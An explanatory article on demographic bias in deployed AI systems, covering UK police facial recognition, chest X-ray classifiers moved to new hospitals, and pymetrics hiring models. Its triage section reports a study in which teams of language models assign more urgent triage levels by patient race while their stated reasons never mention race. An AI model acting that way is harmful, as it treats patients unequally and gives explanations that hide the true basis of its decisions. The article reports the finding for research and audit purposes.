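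The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, the police watchdog for England and Wales, to examine whether the bias had affected anyone. Its inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. Some acted on a possible match without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action.

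The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Officers had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which makes the results less reliable. Forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database could still be falsely matched.

According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. This is weak evidence of safety because, as CaraComp notes from the inspection, police did not always record their use of the software. An innocent person whom officers question and release may also never learn why they became a suspect. Neither account of the inspection includes a count of people harmed.

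### The replacement and the new rules

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and the same numbers of searches. Idemia uses a different scale. The lowest score for two photographs of the same person was 3,981 and the highest for two different people was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave no errors of either kind and no difference between groups.

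Outside that range, differences reappeared. The two algorithms are easiest to compare at settings with similar overall false positive rates:

| Algorithm and threshold | All | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| Idemia, 1,860 | 10.0% | 15.6% | 7.9% |

Idemia's gaps are much smaller, and at a threshold of 2,212 they could be due to chance. But at a very strict threshold of 7,727, Idemia missed 9.8% of the Black women and 4.0% of the white men who were in the database.

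The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the new algorithm "highly accurate and without bias". The test supports this for one range of thresholds and for good photographs. With blurred images, the scores of correct matches could fall until they overlap with those of strangers, and the police would again have to choose between missed suspects and false positives. The sample is also small. Even if none of 60 Black women produces a false match, the share of all Black women who would do so could still be as high as about 5%.

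According to the Home Office's second *Summary* (2025), on the Idemia tests, officials will base the recommended settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and will monitor the system in use. Police can still change the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". The department expected the algorithm to enter service in 2026, but now says forces can start adopting it in 2027.

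On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported, the government promised a new law on police use of facial recognition. The plan would require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies and gives the watchdog the functions of several existing regulators.

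The announcement does not mention thresholds, but a test for bias means little unless it specifies one. The Cognitec algorithm would have shown no difference in false positives at a threshold of 0.90 and a severe one at 0.75. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked who would judge whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable, and how national standards would emerge. These are practical questions, since in 2024 police chiefs undid a measure against bias within a month without changing the algorithm.

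### Earlier audits and new releases

Researchers had already shown that a new release can reduce such gaps. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. This is a different task from finding that person in a database. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that dark-skinned women were well represented. All three systems had error rates below 1% for lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women.

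Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Megvii and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The comparison suggests public criticism pushed the first three companies to improve, though they also knew which test they had to pass. Microsoft announced it had both expanded its training data and improved its classifier, so the re-audit cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

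### When more data for a group helps

Adding more examples from the smaller group does not always improve a real model, though it would improve the lopsided model in the earlier arithmetic example. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested this remedy on chest X-rays, skin images, handwritten digits and online comments. They fine-tuned each already trained model on 11 equally sized sets of examples, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Because the sets were the same size, any change came from the mix rather than from extra data.

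The effect varied widely. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its fine-tuning data included only older patients or none. A skin-image model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data had included none of them. The usual rules of thumb, that more examples will help a group if it made up a small share of the original training data or if the model initially performed poorly on it, did not reliably predict which groups would benefit.

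Alloula and colleagues propose that whether a model can apply what it learns from one group to another depends on how far apart the groups lie in the model's internal lists of numbers. If the lists for men and women with the same disease overlap almost completely, what the model learns from one group also applies to the other. If the lists form separate clusters, the model needs examples from both groups.

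Part of this idea has been proved for the case where developers retrain only the model's last layer. Suppose that, among people with the same true label, the chance that a list of numbers falls in any given region differs between two groups by at most ε. The last layer assigns an answer to each region, so its accuracy on those people can also differ between the groups by at most ε. If ε is 0.02, no choice of fine-tuning data can create an accuracy gap of more than 2 percentage points between the groups for that label. Groups can also be far apart and still gain nothing from a different mix of data. In the experiments, however, changing the mix generally had a stronger effect when the groups were further apart.

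None of these experiments involved face search, which has to tell individuals apart rather than sort pictures into two classes. But the National Physical Laboratory found that most wrong candidates belonged to the same demographic group as the probe, which suggests that the Cognitec algorithm places these groups in different regions. If the hypothesis carries over to faces, more training photographs of Black women would probably help. Cognitec could test this directly by retraining its network on a different mix of faces, but outsiders can only compare successive releases.

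## Medical models moved to a new setting

Unlike replacing a face-search algorithm, moving a medical model to a new hospital changes the setting rather than the model. The new hospital's patients, scanners and record-keeping often differ from those behind the training data. Chest X-rays are useful for studying the effects because hospitals in several countries have released large collections of them.

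A chest X-ray classifier gives each image a score for one finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### What a model can read from an X-ray

A classifier can reach a high AUC without recognising much disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% were labelled "pneumonia", and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. The model had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two places combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Much of its apparent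 skill came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify where an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two places. It picked up the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but most other regions of an image were also enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network separated their images without error. A model can use a scanner's make as a shortcut, just as it can use snow in the background to recognize a snowmobile.

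To measure the shortcut's effect, the team built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. When 5% of the training images from each source showed pneumonia, the model's AUC was 0.739 on images from those two sources and 0.732 at a third hospital network, in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those two sources but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

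Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up clearly on the next X-ray, so a model can also learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six newer models trained to match images with written reports. All six did worse on collapsed lungs without a drain, and patients without a drain are the most likely to be still waiting for a diagnosis.

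AI models can also identify a patient's race from an X-ray, though doctors apparently cannot. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the race that patients had reported. The models reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals they had not seen. The researchers looked for an explanation but didn't find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. One ninth of the image was usually enough for the models to predict race. Heart ultrasound seems to be different. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions from these scans were less accurate, carried over poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on other differences between the patients.

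A model that can detect a patient's age or race from an image can use it as a shortcut for diagnosis. If 20% of the older patients in the training data have an enlarged heart and 2% of the younger ones do, the model can reduce its average error by lowering the score of everyone who looks young. However, young patients who do have an enlarged heart will then fall below the diagnostic threshold more often.

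### Fair at the first hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined how such shortcuts relate to unequal errors, and whether a correction still works when a model is used elsewhere. They used six public collections of chest X-rays, two from Bethesda and one each from Boston, Stanford, Alicante in Spain and Hanoi. They trained most of the models on the 357,167 Boston images. The four tasks were to recognise fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or an X-ray with no finding. They combined these tasks with four demographic attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts, for a total of 3,456 models.

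To measure *demographic encoding*, the team froze each disease model and trained a simple second model to predict the patient's group from the first model's internal list of numbers. If the second model predicts well, the list contains information about the patient's group. Yang and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the disease score depends on that information.

The fairness measure was the gap between two groups in how often a model called ill patients healthy. This gap reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Models that encoded age, race or sex more strongly had larger gaps. The correlation between encoding strength and gap size was 0.82 for age on the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race on fluid around the lungs and 0.59 for sex on collapsed lungs, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

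Two corrections worked well on the Boston data. GroupDRO gives more weight during training to groups on which the model does badly. DANN adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the model's internal representation, and adjusts the model until those predictions fail. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest patients. Both corrections could close that gap at about the same AUC. However, on the "no finding" task, the models with the most equal error rates tended to have the least equal calibration, as one would expect from the theorem on risk scores when disease rates differ.

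The team then ran the Boston models on the other five collections. Accuracy carried over fairly well: models that ranked patients best in Boston tended to do so elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the gaps between age groups in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For detecting collapsed lungs, the correlation for gaps between groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three a weak positive one, so a fairness test in Boston was a decent guide for about half of them.

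One model trained on the Stanford images wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at Stanford about equally often, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. When the same model was applied unchanged to the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues compared several rules that a developer with only the first hospital's data could use to choose a model, across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps in the outside collections than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the first hospital's data. Among the training methods, DANN performed best. The evidence on race is more limited than the 42 combinations suggest, because only the Boston and Stanford collections record it.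 The researchers also noted that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test such models on outside data.

### Why the balance is lost

Using one threshold for all patients can produce uneven performance across groups, even on familiar data. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, describes a test on the Stanford images with the threshold set to flag 20% of all patients without the finding. Performance in detecting fluid around the lungs, measured as the share of true cases caught minus the share of false alarms, was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups.

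A model without that problem can still acquire it, because an error rate is an average over different kinds of patients. Suppose three hospitals each X-ray 1,000 women and 1,000 men. At a fixed threshold, the model flags 90% of advanced cases, 50% of early cases and 10% of healthy people, whatever their sex. Every hospital has 150 men with advanced disease and 50 with early disease, so the model misses 15 + 25 = 40 of 200 sick men. Only the women differ:

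| Hospital | Women with advanced disease | Women with early disease | Sick women missed | Sick men missed | Flagged women who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 50 | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| B | 300 | 100 | 20% | 20% | 84% |
| C | 50 | 150 | 40% | 20% | 60% |

At hospital B, women are ill twice as often as at hospital A, and the error rates stay equal. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that a change in how many patients are sick cannot change the error rates of a fixed model with a fixed threshold, provided that sick and healthy patients in each group look the same as before. The selection rate does change, rising from 24% of women at hospital A to 38% at hospital B, and so does the chance that a flagged woman is ill. A correction that had equalised selection rates at hospital A would therefore fail at hospital B. They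 also proved that a useful model can keep selection rates equal after disease rates change only if the changes in the two groups are in one particular ratio.

At hospital C, as many women are ill as at hospital A, but most of them are at an early stage, perhaps because a screening programme sends them for X-rays sooner. The model now misses twice as large a share of sick women as of sick men. Lowering the threshold for everyone doesn't restore the balance. If the model then flags 95% of advanced cases and 70% of early ones, it misses 24% of sick women and 11% of sick men, and it also flags more healthy people. A separate threshold for women could equalise the shares of sick women and men missed, but it would cause more false alarms among women.

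Sometimes a correction causes the imbalance. Suppose the first hospital's scanner makes women's scores five points too low, and the developers correct this by adding five points. Sick patients of both sexes then average 70 and healthy ones 50, with a standard deviation of 10. With a threshold of 60, the model misses 16% of sick patients and flags 16% of healthy ones. The second hospital's scanner doesn't have this fault, so the correction makes women's scores five points too high. The model now misses only 7% of sick women but flags 31% of healthy ones, while both figures for men stay at 16%. Without the correction, the model would have been fair at the second hospital, though not at the first.

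The X-ray collections differ in all these ways at once, so the 2024 study cannot show which difference caused the problem. About 40% of the Boston images had no finding, against 10% of the Stanford ones. An outdated threshold can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues set a new one for each collection. Labels also vary. Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai labels counted an X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which helps explain the rate of 34%. Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) warn in *Bias by Design?* that labels reflecting one hospital's diagnostic habits may not hold at another.

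### How much demographic information to remove

The problem persists in newer models, including one trained without disease labels, which can themselves be biased. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this model, CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with doctors' reports. On 666 Stanford images, it matched or beat three radiologists at recognising several findings, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. On the much larger Boston collection, it wrongly cleared women, younger patients and Black patients more often than others. Whether a patient was Black could be predicted from the model's internal numbers with an AUC of 0.78, while the radiologists identified race little better than chance. The comparison with radiologists rests on few patients. If Black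 patients made up the same share of the 666 images as of the whole Stanford collection, only about 36 images were of Black patients.

Developers keep proposing new corrections. *Stride-Net* (2026), which introduces one, describes the gains from earlier corrections as often "inconsistent or brittle" across datasets and settings. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) challenge the 2024 study's advice to prefer models with little demographic encoding. They argue that some encoding is unavoidable, and even necessary, when a disease is more common in one group, because the signs of the disease then carry information about the group.

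If a model's internal numbers contain no information about a patient's sex, it must flag equal shares of women and men as ill. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women are ill, and the model flags 20% of each. It then misses at least 10 of every 100 men and wrongly flags at least 10 of every 100 women. Whatever share the model flags, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their disease rates, which is 20 percentage points here.

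A weaker requirement avoids this. Developers can remove the trace of sex separately among the sick and among the healthy, so that the model may still flag more men because more men are ill. Parikh and colleagues compared the two versions on X-rays from the Stanford collection, after deleting half of the women with the disease to widen the difference in disease rates. These are the results for fluid in the lungs:

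| Training | AUC for the disease | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Trace of sex removed overall | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Trace of sex removed among sick and healthy separately | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On X-rays, both versions made error rates more equal and calibration less equal, much as Yang and colleagues had found. The damage was clearer on a Dutch census dataset. When the trace of sex was removed overall, the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

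None of the methods removed the demographic information completely. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because the methods they used also fell short and removed only the excess. They agree that ordinary training encodes more demographic information than a model needs, and that reducing it is worthwhile. This fits the 2024 finding, since Yang and colleagues chose the accurate models that encoded the least demographic information, and all of those still encoded some. Parikh and colleagues simulated the differences in disease rates and did not move their X-ray models to another hospital, so the 2024 study remains the better evidence on transfer.

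### Teams of language models in emergency triage

A model's setting also changes when its answer goes to other models before it reaches a doctor. Some developers now combine several language models into a team, hoping to average out individual models' mistakes. Each model answers a medical question separately, then reads the others' answers and revises its own, and a final step produces one decision. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether such teams also average out bias.

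Wang and colleagues took 120 real cases from an American emergency-department database and turned each into a short description. They then made versions that differed in a single word, such as "a 47-year-old Black male" and "a 47-year-old White male". The models worked in teams, each made up of five copies of one model. They assigned a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and made decisions on tests, admission and pain relief. The study used five models with between 14 and 70 billion parameters and four arrangements that determined whose answers each copy could read, giving 20 combinations.

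These models would have passed a check of accuracy by group, because on the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, each model's average error on the Black and White versions differed by at most 0.034 of a level. But comparing the two versions of the same case showed that, before any discussion, the models changed the triage level with the patient's race in 6% to 11% of comparisons. In most of these, the Black version got the more urgent level. The teams' decisions leaned the same way in all 20 combinations, each of which ran three times. Of the 60 runs, 57 favoured the Black version and three showed no difference.

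In one case, a man with a history of cardiac arrest had a fever two days after a procedure. When he was described as White, all five copies chose level 3. When he was described as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, and all five agreed on level 2 after one round of discussion. Each record looks like a reasonable team consensus, and the difference appears only when the two are compared. Wang and colleagues call this *disparity laundering*. In a rerun in which two of the models also had to state their reasons, the decision differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations given for those pairs mentioned race.

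The differences were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level on average, but their consistent direction is the firm result. In one arrangement of Meta's Llama model, for example, the Black version got a more urgent level in 14 of 360 comparisons and the White version in none. Wang and colleagues also stress that every model had at least one arrangement in which the gap stayed the same or grew. Across all 20 combinations, however, it grew in 12, shrank in seven and stayed level in one, and many of these changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The same paired test also found the race bias in single models, so it did not take a team to reveal it. Wang and colleagues have better evidence of a team-only bias for sex. In one arrangement, a preference for ordering scans for men emerged during the discussion and was absent from the final decision, but this rests on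 ten cases.

This effect runs in the opposite direction to the underdiagnosis in the X-ray studies. Wang and colleagues argue that more urgent triage can still do harm, because urgent care is limited and moving one patient forward for a reason unrelated to illness makes another wait. Their simulation can't measure that wait, because it has no queue, staff or patients whose condition might get worse. More urgent triage might also help some patients, since most of these models rated patients as less urgent than the hospital had. In a real department, a nurse sees the patient and may overrule the software or trust it too much. The experiment also isolates the effect of one word, whereas real Black and White patients may arrive with different histories and records. The recorded triage levels are human judgements, so agreement with them does not prove that a decision was right. Wang and colleagues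 describe their teams as research probes, and the results don't show that any hospital has triaged patients this way.

The obvious fixes did not work in the simulation. Telling the final step to ignore race, or deleting race from the text it read, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level, because the copies' triage numbers already contained the difference. Asking every copy to set stereotypes aside widened the gap in 17 of 20 combinations. The paper's own remedy gives each copy a different version of the patient. When every copy could read all the others, the gap between the copy that saw the Black version and the copy that saw the White one shrank by 67% to 94%. When each copy read only the one before it, the gap grew in three of the five models.

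Giving every copy a description without race was simpler. This necessarily removed the gap, and accuracy barely changed. The method works when one inserted word is the only difference between two patients, but real records contain other clues to race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

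## Hiring models corrected for fairness before use

The company pymetrics sold employers a hiring assessment based on online games. It built a fairness correction into its models before using them to screen applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that the models scored between December 2018 and December 2022. About 3.4 million people submitted them for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them large firms. pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily. It could ask the researchers to remove confidential business information, but it had no say over the findings.

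### From games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning. pymetrics converts each person's play into numbers, called features, and stores them. If the person applies for another job through pymetrics within 330 days, the model for that job uses the stored features.

For each client, pymetrics trains a model to tell two sets of players apart. The positive examples are at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, and the negative examples are random profiles from pymetrics's database. The model then gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 58.2% of a position's applicants pass. Bommasani and colleagues count applicants who aren't recommended as rejected, because each position attracts about 2,400 applications,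 too many for recruiters to read.

The positive examples reflect the employer's past choices, so good candidates whom the firm turned away can't appear among them. The label is a proxy, because someone who plays the games like the current staff would not necessarily do the job well. The employer also supplies performance records that help pymetrics decide which employees to use as examples, so a manager's unfair ratings can affect the choice. With so few examples, a habit that the staff happen to share, such as playing fast, can also look like a sign of ability.

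pymetrics does not give its models anyone's race or sex, but the games contain traces of both. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, audited the company's code in 2020 and compared 64 game features between each pair of five racial and ethnic groups. They found statistically significant differences in 112 of the 640 comparisons, so a model can favour one group without receiving any information about race.

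To correct for this, pymetrics tests its models before launch on a *bias group*, typically more than 10,000 past players who reported their sex and race, with equal proportions from each group. The software calculates how often a model would recommend members of each group, and searches for a combination of game features that predicts well while keeping every impact ratio above 0.8. If no combination passes, pymetrics can work with the client to choose different employees as examples. If that also fails, it does not launch a model.

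### The four-fifths rule

The limit of 0.8 comes from US guidelines on employee selection, published in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination, uses it to identify *adverse impact* on a group. As Bommasani and colleagues apply the rule, a group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's and the difference is also statistically significant. The second condition requires a *z* of at least 1.96:

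*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates of the group with the highest rate and the group being compared with it, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

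Suppose a firm selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 6 of 20 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.6, but *z* is only 1.6, so the difference could be due to chance. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, *z* is 5.2 and the firm fails the test. A small employer's selection rates can therefore be just as unequal as a large one's without meeting the definition of adverse impact.

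Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it isn't automatically illegal. The employer may try to show that the hiring procedure serves a business need. Investigators can then consider whether a less discriminatory procedure would serve the same need.

### How pooling hides a difference

A vendor that screens for many employers can calculate one impact ratio for all its applicants or a separate one for each position. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), uses a warehouse job and a finance job to explain why the choice matters. Here is a version with invented numbers:

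| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Finance job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Both together | 660 of 1,200 (55%) | 610 of 1,200 (51%) |

In the pooled figures, the model recommends Black applicants at a slightly higher rate than white applicants, and the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) is 0.92. For the finance job, Black applicants do worse, and the ratio is 0.6. This gap doesn't show in the pooled figures because five-sixths of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the model recommends most people. If the model had recommended Black finance applicants at the white rate, 40 more of them would have been recommended.

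The guidelines were written for a single employer, and they assess each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a vendor's models need the same treatment, and that reporting only pooled results is at best incomplete. They note that the official example for New York City's law on hiring audits appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

### Pooled and separate results

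The researchers tested positions for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They found these results:

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
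| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The pooled selection rates pass easily because the Black rate is 90% of the white rate. When positions are tested separately, far more show adverse impact on Black or Asian applicants than on Hispanic or white applicants. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to at most 5%. Before this correction, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

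Those 82 positions were unusually popular, so a tenth of the positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications, 39,986 in all. The 26% is a share of applications, although Stanford HAI's summary describes it as a share of Black applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions was 30.70%. If the models had recommended every group at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have passed.

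Adverse impact on Black applicants varied by occupation, appearing in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions. Even averages within an occupation group mostly hid adverse impact, since the average impact ratio for Black or Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

Sex alone made little difference, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. But when Bommasani and colleagues combined race and sex, 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of this increase may come from the method, because dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, which the rule compares with every other group's rate.

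### The audit that the models passed

Wilson and colleagues had judged pymetrics favourably. The company paid for their audit through a grant to their university, in full and before seeing the results. Four of its employees co-authored the published paper, though the auditors say the employees did not alter the methods or results.

The auditors confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and did not train models on race or sex. They also fed it manipulated data about a client's employees to see whether a biased model could get past its checks. Each time, either the software found a model that passed the four-fifths rule or the process stopped. Some groups had more missing game data than others, but different ways of filling the gaps did not change the result. Before any launch, a data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and another data scientist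 had to review it.

The audit covered only the test before launch. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex, and they did not examine whether the games predict job performance. The full report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, also excludes the company's yearly checks on models already in use. The audit and the later study can both be right, because a model may meet the four-fifths rule on the bias group and break it on the people who apply for a particular job.

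### Why the correction did not hold

Bommasani and colleagues found that many positions had adverse impact, but they could not see how pymetrics developed each model, so any explanation of the causes is conjecture.

One likely cause is distribution shift. The bias group consists of past players who applied for all sorts of jobs, and the applicants for any one job may differ from them. Suppose a model recommends 60% of cautious players and 30% of bold ones, whatever their race. In the bias group, half the Black players and half the white players are cautious, so the model recommends 45% of each and passes with an impact ratio of 1. For one finance job, however, 80% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants are cautious. The model recommends 54% of the white applicants and 39% of the Black applicants, so the impact ratio falls to 0.72. Distribution shift also affected the model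 in the hospital example, which missed more sick women once more of them came in at an early stage.

Wilson and colleagues saw this risk but could not check directly whether the bias group resembled real job seekers. They considered the yearly checks a reasonable safeguard, and pymetrics said it would withdraw and retrain any model that failed them. But thousands of people can apply before a yearly check takes place, and there seems to be no public evidence of how often pymetrics replaced a model.

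The company also enforced fairness for each model, whereas the researchers measured it for each position. Its 555 models served 1,746 positions, or about three each, so a model that passed once could screen several sets of applicants, at different firms or in different countries. The company's written procedure, which the full audit report quotes, did call for a separate calculation for each position and location, but before launch a position has no applicants to use in that calculation.

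Chance may explain some of the failures. The significance test checks only whether two selection rates differ, not whether the true impact ratio is below 0.8. For example, a model with a true ratio of 0.85 might recommend 50% of white applicants and 42.5% of Black applicants on average. In a position with 3,000 white and 300 Black applicants, chance would push the observed ratio below 0.8 about one time in five, and the difference would be large enough to count as significant. The correction for repeated testing does not remove such cases, because the two rates do differ. Chance is a weaker explanation for the largest positions, and about 23% of the flagged positions account for 80% of the affected applications. Repeating the calculation on each position's next applicants would help distinguish chance from a lasting fault.

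Some models may have had a different correction, or none. Wilson and colleagues inspected seven completed models, and pymetrics let clients change the fairness test. The study also covers 18 months before the audit and more than two years after it.

All these explanations support measuring impact ratios on each job's own applicants, soon after launch and again whenever the applicants change. A larger bias group wouldn't help if its members still differed from the people who apply.

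### Rejection by every employer

When one vendor screens for many employers, its models may also reject the same people repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models shared by different companies. Someone who applied to two companies with the same model received the same score twice, probably without knowing it. Few applicants did this. But even separate models use the same stored game features, so one bad session can count against a person for most of a year.

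If employers decide independently, the chance that all of them reject an applicant is the product of their rejection rates. With a rejection rate of 41.8% at each of four positions, that chance is 0.418⁴, or about 3%. In the data, 10% of the people who applied to exactly four positions were rejected from all of them. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, 4% (about 21 people) were rejected from all ten, whereas the same simple calculation gives less than 0.02%. The figure for four positions is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people.

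The rejections were clearly not independent, but that alone doesn't show that sharing a vendor caused the pattern. Suppose half of all applicants are weak and face a 60% chance of rejection everywhere, while the other half face a 20% chance. The average is 40%, so if rejections were independent, 2.6% of people who apply to four positions would be rejected by all four. The true figure is 6.6%, even if the four employers have nothing in common, because weak applicants face the higher chance of rejection at each one.

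Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. However, the economists had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly under any screening method. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of information about applicants' quality affects their finding on repeated rejection, though not their finding of adverse impact.

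The researchers also ran a simulation that would be impossible with human recruiters. They asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and got results for 939 people. Even the least successful person would have received 52 recommendations, though a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter. People seldom apply that widely, so the researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed them. Applicants had to try 25 of these models before the share rejected by all of them fell below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

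### What the data leave open

Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race, although pymetrics had told its auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The gap may arise because employers can stop the company from collecting this information. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total harm, since they could not count affected people who did not report their race or analyze positions where too few applicants did. That is reasonable for the totals, but the impact ratio for a single position could be wrong in either direction if the people who answered differ from those who didn't.

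The researchers also had no measure of job performance, so they cannot say whether the people pymetrics recommended were better at the work, or whether a fairer model would have chosen equally good staff. They don't know what recruiters did with the recommendations. They also applied a US rule to applicants from around the world, most commonly from London, so the 82 positions are not 82 potential violations of US law.

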